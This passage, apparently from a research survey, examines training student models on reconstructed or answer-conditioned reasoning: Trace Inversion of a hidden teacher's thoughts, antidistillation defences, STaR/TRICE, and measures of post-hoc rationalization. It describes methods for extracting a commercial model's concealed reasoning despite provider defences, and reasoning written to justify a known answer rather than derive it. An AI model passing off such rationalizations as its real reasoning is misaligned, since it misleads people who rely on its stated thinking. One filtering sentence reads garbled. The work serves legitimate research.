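Training on answers and summaries alone made the student worse, so the untrained student is again the fairer baseline. On JEEBench, training on the real reasoning raised the student's score by 15.4 points, and training on the reconstructions with summaries raised it by 8.0, which is 52% of that gain. Reconstructions without summaries raised it by only 1.4 points. On MATH500, the real reasoning added only one point, so we can't learn much about the reconstructions from that test.

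The summaries therefore made a bigger difference to the student than to the overlap score, which they raised by less than four points. Perhaps the annotator could learn from them which approach R1 had taken, and a few words about the approach can change a whole solution.

R1-Weak's reasoning was useful for training the annotator, even though it was harmful when the student copied it directly. This is probably because the annotator learned from R1-Weak how to structure long reasoning, while R1's answers and summaries supplied better content. The student's 36.3% on JEEBench is slightly above R1-Weak's 32.6%.

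The benefit didn't carry over to every kind of task. A second student, Llama-3.1-8B, fell from 13.1% to 8.8% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, after training on the reconstructions. Training on R1's real reasoning also lowered its score, to 9.8%, so the reconstructions weren't the only problem. Zhang and colleagues suspect a mismatch between mathematical reasoning and what programming requires. On Zhu and colleagues' terminal tasks, a student trained with Trace Inversion also did worse than the untrained one.

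### Reconstructions that beat the originals

In seven of 24 comparisons, a student trained on reconstructed reasoning outscored one trained on R1's real reasoning. Six of the seven used an annotator trained on R1 rather than on R1-Weak. With that annotator and summaries, the Qwen student scored 74.4% on MATH500, against 72.2% with the real reasoning. Without summaries, the Llama student scored 62.0%, against 59.6%.

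Zhang and colleagues explain that R1's reasoning contains backtracking and dead ends, which are noise for a student. An annotator that already has the answer can reason straight towards it, which "denoises" the original.

This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The seven margins range from 0.1 to 2.4 points, and on 500 questions a 2.2-point lead is 11 questions, which could be chance. The reconstructions were also only slightly shorter than the originals, at 5,767 tokens against 6,131, so the annotator can't have removed much. Zhang and colleagues don't report counting dead ends in either version. The Qwen student's results could also be due to a Qwen annotator's text being closer to what a Qwen student would write anyway, though that wouldn't explain the Llama student's results.

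The printed reconstructions don't look especially clean. In the vector example, the annotator reaches k = −1/3, then writes "Wait, let me check if there are other possibilities" and decides that there aren't. It had the answer before it began, so the check was never going to change anything. A student that learns to write such checks will apply them to answers that could be wrong. It might catch some mistakes that way, or it might have learned from the examples that such checks always pass.

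Another reconstruction is about how many soldiers to add to a platoon so that it divides evenly into groups of 7 and of 12. Near the end, the annotator writes that 84 + (84 − 2) = 82. The sum is 166, but 82 is the correct answer to the question. The annotator had already worked that out correctly, so the slip didn't affect the result. But a model that hadn't been given the answer could have added the numbers and answered 166.

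### A teacher whose reasoning nobody can compare

With GPT-5.4 mini as the teacher, there is no original to compare with, and only the students' scores remain. These are the results on JEEBench:

| What the student trained on | Qwen student | Llama student |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 28.3% | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 27.6% | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers | 1.6% | 5.5% |
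| R1-Weak's own reasoning | 19.7% | 11.3% |
| Reconstructions, annotator trained on R1-Weak | 31.6% | 16.8% |
| R1's own reasoning | 43.7% | 23.8% |
| Reconstructions, annotator trained on R1 | 43.7% | 19.9% |

The 1.6% result is so low that the student had probably stopped giving answers in a usable form. It supports the view that summaries alone make poor training material, though *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) found that students learned something from commercial models' summaries.

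Zhang and colleagues emphasize the rise from 19.7% with R1-Weak's own reasoning to 31.6% with the reconstructions. Compared with no training, the Qwen student gained 3.3 points and the Llama student 0.2. The annotator trained on R1 produced much better results, but R1's reasoning is publicly available, and students trained directly on it did as well or better on this exam. On MATH500, the reconstructions did better for Qwen (76.0% against 72.2%) but worse for Llama (52.4% against 59.6%).

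So it's hard to say how much of GPT-5.4 mini's ability the students acquired. R1 is about as strong as GPT-5.4 mini (87.1% against 85.1% on JEEBench), which left little to gain from the hidden teacher. Zhang and colleagues expect Trace Inversion to be most useful when the hidden teacher is much stronger than any open model. The runs with R1-Weak come closest to that situation, and their JEEBench gains over the untrained students were small.

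Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the reconstructions match GPT-5.4 mini's real reasoning. They write that this "does not matter in practice" as long as the student improves, which is reasonable if the goal is a better student. It would still be a mistake to read the reconstructions as a record of how GPT-5.4 mini thinks, since only OpenAI could compare them with the originals.

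Outsiders could run a weaker check by summarising each reconstruction and comparing that summary with the one GPT-5.4 mini returned. A clear mismatch would be evidence against the reconstruction, but a match would be weaker evidence for it, because many lines of reasoning fit a vague summary and the annotator has read the summary and can write to fit it.

### Altering visible reasoning so that it teaches less

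Providers can also change the reasoning they show so that it stays readable but is less useful to a student. Antidistillation sampling does this while the teacher is generating the reasoning. It uses a small stand-in for the student to help estimate which next tokens would teach the student most, and makes those tokens less likely.

Allouah and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student. The defence cut the student's accuracy from about 57% to 34% when training weighted every example equally. When training gave more weight to the examples that seemed most useful, another student trained on the same altered reasoning reached 52%, so most of the protection disappeared.

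The defence also made the teacher worse for ordinary users. Its accuracy fell from 87% to 82%, it took almost three times as long to write its reasoning, and the reasoning became harder to check. One example that the second student would largely ignore begins with a spaceship's speed and then repeats the word "raiding" over and over. Another defence, which needs less computation and blends the teacher's predictions with those of a small model, kept the reasoning more readable and limited the second kind of student to 49%.

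Zhang and colleagues point out that defences of this sort don't affect Trace Inversion, which can work from the answers without the visible reasoning. But their results suggest that answers alone don't help much when the open model is weak.

How faithful the visible reasoning is to the teacher depends on whether it is altered during generation or afterwards. Antidistillation sampling alters it during generation, so the teacher conditions its answer on the altered text, which is why its accuracy fell. Other defences rewrite the reasoning after the teacher has finished. This leaves the answer unchanged, but users see reasoning that the teacher never wrote or used. Allouah and colleagues also tested a rewriting defence and found that it can seriously reduce the quality of the reasoning.

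## Mathematics students trained on reasoning written with the answer in view

The Trace Inversion experiments can't show whether seeing the answer did any harm, because the students trained on reconstructions differed from the others in several ways. Mathematics allows a cleaner test because a program can check the answers, and the same model can write reasoning for the same problem with and without seeing the answer.

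### Showing a model the answers it missed

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had the language model GPT-J attempt a set of training questions and kept the reasoning that led to correct answers. When the model got a question wrong, they marked the correct answer in the prompt and asked for the reasoning again. For example, one multiple-choice question was about where you put your grapes just before checking out, with "grocery cart" marked as correct. They then deleted the hints, so the training data looked as if the model had solved every question unaided, and trained GPT-J on all the reasoning that ended in a correct answer. They repeated the cycle with the improved model.

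Adding the step with the hint, called rationalization, raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, from 68.8% to 72.5%. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, accuracy rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%, but rationalization had supplied reasoning for just 0.5% of the training questions, so it had little chance to help or harm.

Zelikman and colleagues also found correct answers with bad reasoning. In one common pattern, the model wrote that the answer must have some property mentioned in the question, asserted that the correct option had it, and stopped there. A filter that checks only the final answer doesn't remove this kind of reasoning.

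TRICE, the method from *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, treats the reasoning as an unobserved variable. It aims to raise the total probability of the right answer across all the lines of reasoning that could lead to it:

log p(a | h) = log Σ p(r | h) · p(a | h, r)

Here *h* is the question, *r* the reasoning and *a* the answer, and Σ sums over every possible *r*. To raise this total, the model should train on reasoning drawn from the posterior, p(r | h, a). TRICE uses the answer as a hint only once per question, to get the first reasoning it stores. The model then keeps attempting the question without the hint, and each correct attempt replaces the stored reasoning. Reasoning written with the hint therefore stays in storage only for questions the model still can't solve without it.

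TRICE also corrects a bias in STaR, which in effect optimizes p(a | h) instead of its logarithm. The gradient of p is p times the gradient of log p, so STaR gives each question an extra weight equal to the model's current chance of solving it. A question the model solves 1% of the time gets a fiftieth of the extra weight of one it solves half the time. Rationalization should make up for this, but it sometimes fails too, and then the hardest questions drop out of training.

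With Google's PaLM 2-M model, STaR reached 53.5% on GSM8K and TRICE reached 74.7%. STaR ended up with no correct reasoning for about a fifth of the training questions, compared with about 1% for TRICE. A simpler correction may be enough. Sampling several attempts made without seeing the answer and keeping the correct ones scored 77.9% on GSM8K, though it did worse than TRICE on 27 other reasoning tasks (64.6% against 72.8%).

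The paper also describes a failed attempt to train an annotator that sees the answer. The annotator learned to write almost exactly what the model would have written without the answer, and then to add the correct answer at the end, even when its working had led to a different one.

### The same problems with and without the answer

STaR and TRICE differ in too many ways for a comparison of them to isolate the effect of seeing the answer. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, July 2026) reports an experiment designed to isolate it.

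The researchers gave Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model, each mathematics problem under two prompts. One contained only the problem, and the other added the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. They discarded attempts that ended in a wrong answer and kept the 935 problems that the model had solved under both prompts, with one piece of reasoning per prompt. Then they fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B on the reasoning written without the answer and another on the reasoning written with it, using identical training settings. They ran a similar experiment with 379 programming problems, using a reference solution as the answer and keeping only programs that passed the tests.

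| Benchmark | Answer-blind | Answer-conditioned | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.4% | 90.5% | 4.9 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 95.1% | 78.9% | 16.2 |
| Minerva (graduate science and mathematics) | 48.7% | 38.5% | 10.2 |
| AIME (olympiad qualifying problems) | 71.7% | 44.4% | 27.2 |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 68.3% | 58.8% | 9.5 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 72.8% | 63.6% | 9.2 |
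| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 54.8% | 54.0% | 0.8 |
| GPQA (multiple-choice science) | 37.6% | 40.2% | −2.6 |

Each score is an average over three training runs. Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before this training, so the answer-blind reasoning left its score about the same and the answer-conditioned reasoning made it much worse. The drop grew with difficulty, from zero on the easiest of the five levels in MATH-500 to about 20 points on the two hardest.

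The student trained on answer-conditioned reasoning did worse partly because it more often failed to finish. It gave no usable answer to 7.4% of MATH-500 problems within the 32,768-token limit, compared with 0.4% for the student trained on answer-blind reasoning. On the problems both students answered, the answer-conditioned student still scored 9.5 points lower.

The answer-conditioned reasoning was also shorter, with a median of 18,200 characters against 24,700 for the answer-blind reasoning. To check whether this caused the harm, Lee and colleagues cut each piece of answer-blind reasoning to the length of its answer-conditioned counterpart, kept the correct answer, and trained another student on the result. That student scored 95.0%, so length wasn't the cause. The same control on the programming problems also removed nearly all of the harm.

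The programming results are less certain than the mathematics results. The MBPP+ penalty ranged from 5.3 to 11.9 points across the three runs, and the HumanEval+ penalty is only 1.6 standard errors from zero.

On the multiple-choice tests, neither difference is distinguishable from noise. Lee and colleagues' explanation is that selecting an option takes little derivation. That's reasonable for MMLU, which mostly tests knowledge, but many GPQA questions need several steps of working. Listing the options may make it easier to recover from a bad start, or a habit learned from mathematics problems may not carry over to questions in another format.

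### Stating the answer before working it out

When the generator was given the answer, its reasoning tended to mention the answer early and then work towards it. Lee and colleagues measure this with the answer-first rate, the share of pieces of reasoning in which the correct answer appears in the first 20% of the text. The rate was 47.4% for answer-conditioned reasoning and 26.6% for answer-blind reasoning.

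A model can mention the answer early without working backwards from it. It may guess correctly and then check its guess, or the answer may be a small number like 2 that comes up by chance. These cases probably account for many of the early mentions in reasoning written without the answer in view, so the difference between the two rates is more informative than either rate alone.

The student trained on answer-conditioned reasoning picked up the habit. Lee and colleagues looked for the first appearance of each model's own final answer in its reasoning on MATH-500, where the prompts contained no answers. The rate was 48.7% for that student, 36.5% for the other student and 38.7% for the original model. The gap between the students wasn't just due to the first one making more mistakes, because their rates were still 45.2% and 35.8% on the 387 problems that all three models solved.

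However, this result depends partly on the method of counting mentions. The answer-conditioned student wrote more at test time, averaging about 17,900 characters per problem against 13,900, so the first 20% of its reasoning covers more text. Counting mentions within a fixed number of characters instead reduced the gap to between 2.3 and 4.4 points on the problems that all three solved.

Training on shorter reasoning made the student write more. The training examples were short because the generator already had the answer when it wrote them. The student has to find the answer itself, and Lee and colleagues think it never learned how to from these examples, so it keeps writing without settling on an answer.

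To test whether the early mentions mattered, they divided the 935 pieces of answer-conditioned reasoning into 438 that stated the answer early and 497 that didn't. A student trained on the early group scored 64.2% on MATH-500, and one trained on the other group scored 86.2%. Because the early group might have contained worse problems to learn from, they also trained students on the answer-blind reasoning for the same two sets of problems. Those students scored 94.0% and 94.8%, respectively. Subtracting this 0.8-point difference from the original 22-point gap leaves 21.2 points attributable to the type of reasoning. Averaged over three runs, the adjusted gap was 16.9 points.

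Next, they took the 438 early pieces and deleted the single line in which the answer first appeared, usually about 1.4% of the text. A student trained on the edited pieces scored 88.8% instead of 64.2%, which recovers 83% of the loss. This is surprising, because the generator knew the answer while writing the rest of the text. Most of the harm apparently came from showing the student an answer before it had been derived. But the score was still below 94.0%, and the late group had also scored lower than its answer-blind counterpart, so filtering out early answers would recover only part of the loss.

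### The request to justify does most of the harm

The answer-conditioned prompt both showed the model the answer and asked for reasoning that leads to it. Lee and colleagues separated these two changes by keeping the answer visible and changing only the instruction.

| Instruction to the generator | Student on MATH-500 | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Write reasoning that arrives at the answer | 78.9% | 16.2 |
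| Derive it from scratch and reveal the answer only at the end | 90.7% | 4.3 |
| Neutral instruction ("final-check") | 93.7% | 1.3 |
| Neutral instruction ("out-of-band") | 94.3% | 0.7 |

The "derive first" instruction removed almost three-quarters of the penalty, and the neutral ones removed nearly all of it. Most of the penalty therefore comes from the request to justify the answer, not from the sight of it. The students in the last two rows trained with a slightly different, memory-saving setup. An answer-blind student trained that way scored 96.2% in its one run, so the real penalty for the neutral instructions may be closer to 2 points.

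It isn't clear why "derive first" did worse than the neutral instructions. One possibility is that telling a model to hold back the answer keeps drawing its attention to the answer. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) describes how telling a model to avoid the answer can backfire in this way.

Lee and colleagues attribute the harm to a mismatch between answer-conditioned reasoning, which is drawn from p(r | h, a), and the reasoning of a student that doesn't know the answer, which has to come from p(r | h). But their answer-blind data also follows p(r | h, a), because they sampled from p(r | h) and kept only the attempts that reached the correct answer. Filtering has the same effect at the High Plains step. On problems that the generator usually solves, filtering removes very little, so a perfect annotator would write nearly the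 same reasoning with or without seeing the answer.

So conditioning on the answer would have been harmless here if done properly. But a model asked to justify an answer doesn't do it properly, because it writes something that sounds like an argument for the answer, which it would rarely have written while looking for an answer. With a neutral instruction, it seems to solve the problem more or less as usual.

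### Losing the hesitation

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on 800 of its own correct responses. Training on responses it had written unaided lowered its MATH-500 score slightly, from 92.2% to 90.9%. Training on responses it had written with a full solution in the prompt lowered the score to 65.5%.

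They attribute the drop to missing expressions of uncertainty. They counted ten words such as "wait", "hmm" and "perhaps". Responses written without help averaged 182.5 of these words, compared with 8.8 for responses written with the full solution in view. A student that doesn't learn to express uncertainty may be worse at noticing its own mistakes. Performance also fell, though by less, when they penalised the same words during reinforcement learning, which supports this explanation.

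Length complicates this comparison, because the guided responses averaged about 2,000 tokens and the unguided ones about 12,000, and Kim and colleagues didn't train a student on responses of matched length. The full solution also included the reasoning behind it, so the model could condense what it had read. When Kim and colleagues removed that reasoning and showed only the short written-up solution, the model's responses went back to about 12,000 tokens, with 159.8 words expressing uncertainty. The prompt asked the model to solve the question, not to justify the solution, which fits the results with the neutral instructions.

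The harm isn't universal either. Kim and colleagues note that a related method, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that can see extra information, improved results in chemistry, tool use and programming while shortening responses. They think this is because the tests covered few kinds of problem or reused problems from the training data. The chemistry questions, for example, had only six main types. A student needs to hesitate on unfamiliar problems, but may not need to when it keeps meeting similar ones.

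### Predicting which models suffer

Lee and colleagues repeated their main experiment with seven other reasoning models, each writing its own training data. The second column shows how many points the answer-first rate rose when the model could see the answer and had to justify it.

| Model | Rise in answer-first rate | Before training | Answer-blind | Answer-conditioned | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
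| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −0.2 | 77.8% | 65.8% | 64.6% | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 9.3 | 88.2% | 92.2% | 83.4% | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 11.0 | 79.6% | 89.7% | 82.4% | 7.3 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 11.1 | 94.4% | 94.8% | 82.6% | 12.2 |
| Nemotron-8B | 17.9 | 95.4% | 92.2% | 74.6% | 17.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.8 | 95.2% | 95.1% | 78.9% | 16.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.2 | 92.6% | 89.6% | 59.8% | 29.8 |
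| Qwen3-4B | 26.6 | 96.0% | 94.0% | 64.8% | 29.2 |

The rise and the penalty are closely correlated, at 0.96. For four of the models, Lee and colleagues predicted the penalty before testing the students. Their prediction of 17.4 points for Nemotron-8B was almost exactly right, and their largest error was 5.4 points, for Qwen3-1.7B. A developer could therefore roughly estimate the penalty by comparing a few hundred pieces of reasoning, without training any students.

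Eight models are a small sample, and the researchers excluded a ninth, Phi-4-reasoning. It had the largest rise, 45.5 points, but both of its students fell below 5%, so there was no meaningful penalty to compare with the prediction.

Answer-conditioned reasoning also harms students other than the model that wrote it. Reasoning from Nemotron lowered a Qwen3-8B student's score by 14.8 points, and reasoning from GLM lowered it by 10.2. When the smaller Qwen3-1.7B was trained on Qwen3-8B's reasoning, its score fell by 6.9 points on average, but that figure is very uncertain because the three runs showed drops of 16.8, −0.2 and 4.0.

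### What rescuing failed problems costs

In the table, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B improved from 79.6% to 82.4% when trained on answer-conditioned reasoning, and to 89.7% when trained instead on answer-blind reasoning for the same problems. Without the second result, the answer-conditioned reasoning would look like good training data, which helps to explain why STaR's rationalization seemed to work.

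STaR shows the model the answer only for problems it has failed, and the main experiment's 935 problems include none of these by design. Lee and colleagues therefore ran a separate test, training one student on reasoning written without the answer for problems the generator had solved, and another on the same data plus reasoning written with the answer in view for problems it had failed. With Qwen3-8B, the added problems made up 45.8% of the larger dataset and lowered the MATH-500 score from 95.2% to 91.2%. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, they made up 27.6% and lowered the score from 92.2% to 90.7%.

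This is consistent with the gain Zelikman and colleagues found. Their model, GPT-J, was far weaker, scoring only 36.6% on CommonsenseQA when it reasoned without fine-tuning, so it had much more to gain from extra examples. CommonsenseQA is also multiple-choice, like the tests on which the answer-conditioned student showed no measurable penalty.

### From an answer to an action

An annotator that explains an agent's logged action is in much the same position as Qwen3-8B with the answer in its prompt. Some annotators even get the harmful instruction, as in SynPlanResearch-R1, where Zeng and colleagues ask Claude to explain why taking the action is reasonable. The instruction from He and colleagues to recreate the thought process behind a click is closer to neutral, but nobody has tested whether the difference matters for agents.

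An agent's action, however, is usually one move among many rather than a final answer, and the history often makes it easy to justify. At the High Plains step, the agent has already seen the notice about two regions and the mention of Colorado. It therefore skips no difficult work by opening its thought with "I should look up the High Plains in the United States", whereas a mathematics student that opens with the number 82 skips all the reasoning needed to reach it.

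The penalty should therefore be largest for actions that contain something the agent had to work out. Suppose someone looks at a column of expenses and types 4,310 into the cell for the total. An annotator that sees the keystrokes may write "The expenses come to 4,310, so I'll enter that." A student trained on many thoughts like this practises stating totals without adding anything up, just as the mathematics students practised stating answers. Code edits and final answers computed from several sources carry the same risk. The programming results are the closest evidence, since an agent's code edit is much like a solution to a programming problem.

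The answer-first rate won't transfer well to agent trajectories. The first 20% of a 60-word thought is 12 words, and even in a good thought the action may appear there, with the reason after it. Developers would need to distinguish between actions that are obvious from the history and actions that require reasoning.

Agents also get feedback, which could make the penalty smaller. An agent that sees useless search results can try another search, whereas a student working on a mathematics problem has only its own reasoning to correct it. But a wrong total entered at step 5 may go unnoticed and spoil the next 40 steps. No experiment has measured which effect is larger.

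The evidence from agents so far doesn't show a drop anywhere near 16 points. Zeng and colleagues' students did no worse when trained on Claude's justifications than when trained on the teacher's original thoughts, though later reinforcement learning could have hidden any damage.

*Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent can learn from hints about actions. One model plays both teacher and student. As teacher, it sees hints drawn from a stronger agent's successful actions, such as a full list of those actions, but writes its own thoughts and chooses its own actions. As student, it works without the hints. Reinforcement learning rewards success, and a penalty discourages the teacher from behaving in ways that would be unlikely without the hints.

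With Qwen3-8B, three versions of this method scored between 40.7% and 44.1% on TravelPlanner, a trip-planning benchmark. The same model scored 32.3% after fine-tuning on the stronger agent's original thoughts, followed by reinforcement learning. The leads on customer-service tasks were only 0.6 to 2.0 points. Results tended to be worse when the hints changed the model's behaviour more. The gains are encouraging, but the teacher's job was to succeed at the task, not to explain a fixed action, and the training was very different from plain fine-tuning.

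*TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) provides evidence that a better annotator can avoid the problem. It used 5,000 examples from the logs of a coding agent built on Claude Fable 5. Wang, an independent researcher, trained an annotator on genuine reasoning from Qwen models, and a critic to tell genuine reasoning from the annotator's imitations. Although the annotator writes with the teacher's answer in view, a student trained on its reasoning scored 68.3% on HumanEval+ and 59.5% on MBPP+, compared with 64.6% and 52.4% for a student trained on the teacher's original reasoning.

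Wang compared this annotator with Trace Inversion, using a different teacher and the same answers for both. The student trained on this annotator's reasoning scored 59.2% and 60.1%, while the one trained on Trace Inversion's scored 3.7% and 6.6%. Both annotators could see the answer, so access to it can't alone explain the gap. Wang noticed that Trace Inversion's reasoning often restated the answer instead of deriving it.

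These numbers should be treated with caution. Each comes from a single run, and the student trained on the original reasoning fell from 66.5% to 33.5% on HumanEval+ partway through training before recovering, so a lead of a few points means little. The paper also promotes a data service based on the method. The training data came from an agent, but both tests consist of standalone programming problems.

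Checking that an attempt succeeded doesn't show whether its reasoning is good to learn from. This part of the mathematics result should carry over to agents whatever the size of the penalty. It applies even more strongly to them, because one successful trajectory can contain 50 thoughts, and the final check gives almost no information about any one of them.

The finding about instructions may also apply to agents. The mathematics experiments support Qin and colleagues' preference for thoughts sampled without sight of the action, but they also suggest an option that takes less compute, which is to show the annotator the action and ask it to work out what to do next rather than defend the action.

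That option remains untested on problems the model cannot solve without help, where developers would need it most. The neutral instructions worked on problems that Qwen3-8B could also solve without seeing the answer, so it could reason as usual and still reach it. At about a quarter of the steps in the CoT-Factory experiments, an open model that was not shown the recorded action failed to reproduce it in eight attempts. At such steps, an annotator that reasons as usual will head towards a different action, and it may have to switch to justifying the recorded action to end there.

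## Measuring how far a reconstructed thought leans on its conclusion

Lee and colleagues looked for answer-driven reasoning by checking whether the correct answer appeared early in the text. That check misses reasoning written to reach a known answer without stating it. In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose three other measures, all of which compare the reasoning with the answer its writer could see.

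### Word overlap, steering and recoverability

In a made-up example, someone asks a chatbot how to keep a basil plant alive indoors, and the reply recommends sunlight, water and good drainage. An annotator sees the question *h* and the reply *a*, and writes reasoning *r* that might have led from one to the other.

Word overlap is the share of the answer's distinctive words that turn up in the reasoning:

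Σ idf(w) · min(n_r(w), n_a(w)) / Σ idf(w) · n_a(w)

Here n_r(w) and n_a(w) count how often the word *w* appears in the reasoning and in the answer, and idf(w) is a weight that is larger for rarer words. The sums skip words like "the" and any word already in the question. Suppose the only words left are "drainage" with a weight of 5, "sunlight" with 3 and "water" with 2. Reasoning that mentions sunlight and water but not drainage scores (3 + 2) / 10 = 0.5.

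The second measure, steering, is how much less uncertain a model becomes about the next token of the reasoning when it can see the answer:

H(next token | h, r so far) − H(next token | h, a, r so far), averaged over the reasoning

H is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. Suppose the reasoning so far is "People usually kill basil by". Without the reply, the model might assign a probability of 1/4 to each of four next words, which gives an entropy of 2 bits. With the reply in its context, it might assign 1/2 to each of two words, which gives 1 bit, so the drop is 1 bit. To save computing time, Peng and colleagues measure the drop at only five points in each piece of reasoning.

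Recoverability is how much easier the answer is to predict after reading the reasoning:

(ℓ(a | h, r) − ℓ(a | h)) / (−ℓ(a | h))

Here ℓ is the answer's average log-probability per token. If the reasoning raises ℓ from −2.0 to −0.8, the score is (−0.8 + 2.0) / 2.0 = 0.6, meaning that the answer's average surprisal has fallen by 60%. Negative scores count as zero.

Peng and colleagues treat high recoverability as a warning sign, whereas Recon and Reinforcement-Learned Teachers select or reward explanations for much the same property. Earlier research on explanations partly supports both views. *RORA* (2024) points out that a bad explanation can score very well on such a measure by restating the answer. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) corrects for explanations that give the answer away, but adds that such explanations aren't necessarily bad.

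### Forbidding the annotator to reveal the answer

Peng and colleagues used questions that real users had asked chatbots and had a strong model, Qwen3-Max, write polished replies. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, then acted as annotator under several different instructions. One was to explain in detail how it got from the question to the solution. This instruction, which Peng and colleagues call neutral, is closer to the request to justify that harmed Lee and colleagues' students than to the neutral instructions that did not harm them. Another version also banned the annotator from revealing or hinting at the solution, and a stronger one added a threat that it would "be severely punished by the Almighty Ruler" if anything leaked.

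| Instruction to the annotator | Word overlap | Steering | Recoverability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the solution | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| The same, with a ban on revealing it | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| The same, with a stronger ban and a threat | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write an outline first (described below) | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

The scores are on a common scale, where 0 is the average for reasoning written without the answer and 50 is the middle of the four methods.

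The stronger ban slightly lowered the annotator's word overlap with the answer, from 41.9 to 40.5. But it raised steering, which measures how much the text depends on the answer from step to step, from 47.5 to 52.7. A developer who only searched for leaked words would think the ban had helped a little.

The stronger ban raises steering much less than seeing the answer does. Before rescaling, steering averaged 0.02 for reasoning written without the answer, 0.32 with the answer and a plain request to explain, and 0.35 with the answer and the stronger ban.

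The rise may not be robust either. When Peng and colleagues repeated the measurement with Qwen3-8B, steering rose only from 49.6 to 50.4. The word-overlap scores were identical to the first set, so the texts were probably the same and only the model used to measure them had changed. An earlier version of their measure, based on how uncertainty varies across the text, didn't reliably show a rise. They also asked two other models to rate how answer-driven the reasoning looked under the ordinary ban. Claude Opus 4.6 rated it very slightly more answer-driven than the reasoning without a ban, and GPT-5.4 rated it slightly less so.

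The safer conclusion is that the bans didn't make the annotator reason as if it hadn't seen the answer. That fits the maths experiments, where telling the model to derive the answer first worked worse than neutral wording.

### The comparison with white bears

Peng and colleagues hypothesize that the rise has a similar cause to a effect seen in people, where being told not to think of a white bear can make it harder to put out of mind. A model that mustn't reveal an answer may have to keep checking its text against that answer, which would give the answer more influence over each word. If this is right, the banned answer should attract more of the model's attention and be easier to detect in its internal activations. They leave those tests to future work.

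Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, ran similar tests with ordinary concepts. For example, they asked models to describe an arctic environment and either told them to include a white bear, told them not to mention one, or left it out of the prompt. The concept was much easier to detect in the activations after a ban than when the prompt left it out, but it was generally easiest to detect when the model had to include it. Average attention to the concept's words was also lower under a ban, although a few parts of the model showed the reverse. So a ban doesn't erase a concept, but these results don't show that a ban generally strengthens it, which Peng and colleagues' explanation requires.

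*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) offers more support. It tested nine open models by telling them not to mention a word, then adding filler text of varying length. In most of the models, the forbidden word was more probable soon after the instruction than after a lot of filler. GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no such effect. However, the instruction contains the word, and models tend to assign higher probability to words that appeared recently, so the ban may not have caused the effect.

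There is also a simpler explanation for the rise in steering. The measure is a difference, so it goes up if the text becomes harder to predict without the answer. An annotator that can't mention drainage might write that "the choice of pot matters for the roots", which is hard to predict from the question alone but easy to predict once the model has read the reply. Avoiding mention of a fact could therefore raise the score without any constant checking.

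### Writing an outline first

Peng and colleagues' alternative gives the annotator a structure to follow instead of a ban:

(h, a) → outline

(h, a, outline) → r

The outline has 6 to 12 steps. Each step has one of eight labels, such as "plan", "infer", "evaluate" or "backtrack", and a short description. The description should leave out any results, so it should be "calculate the ratio" rather than "calculate 0.5". For the basil question, a step might be to infer what the plant lacks indoors. The annotator then writes a paragraph of reasoning for each step.

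This produced the lowest scores on all three measures (last row of the table), but the annotator can still see the answer at both stages. Peng and colleagues derive a limit on how much the outline can reveal about the answer. Each step has one of eight possible labels, which carries at most 3 bits, so the labels in a ten-step outline carry at most 30 bits. The outline's length and any leaks in the descriptions add more. No such limit applies to the second stage, where the annotator turns the outline into full reasoning. The obvious next test would be to hide the answer during that stage, but they don't report doing this.

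The researchers kept the question and swapped the answer to see how much the reasoning changed. On a measure where 1 means no content words in common, the change was 0.903 for ordinary explanations and 0.856 with outlines. The outline reduced the influence of the particular answer only slightly on this test.

The "backtrack" label marks a point where the reasoning abandons an earlier path. It can lead to the same staged checks as in Trace Inversion's reconstructions, because an annotator that knows the answer plans the mistake so that it can correct it.

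Peng and colleagues also trained an annotator for the task, because a prompted one sometimes skipped labels or leaked results into the outline. Qwen3-Max wrote reasoning for a set of questions and answers, and Qwen3-235B turned that reasoning into outlines. The researchers then fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3-235B on the outlines and reasoning, and used it to write 100,000 examples for student models.

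### What the students learned

The table shows Qwen3-8B's scores on ArenaHard (open-ended requests), MultiChallenge (instructions that span a long conversation), GPQA (graduate-level science) and AIME 2025 (competition mathematics). In this experiment, Qwen3-235B was the annotator for every version.

| Reasoning the student trained on | ArenaHard | MultiChallenge | GPQA | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
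| None (untrained) | not given | not given | 58.1 | 70.0 |
| Explain the solution | 50.8 | 38.2 | 49.5 | 33.3 |
| Ban on revealing it | 51.5 | 35.5 | 51.0 | 35.0 |
| Stronger ban | 52.8 | 33.0 | 51.2 | 33.3 |
| Outline first | 56.3 | 39.4 | 53.2 | 40.0 |
| Outline first, trained annotator | 59.5 | 41.2 | 56.6 | 44.2 |

The outline methods beat the bans on every test. The bans raised ArenaHard scores slightly but lowered MultiChallenge scores, so the rise in steering didn't come with a general drop in student performance.

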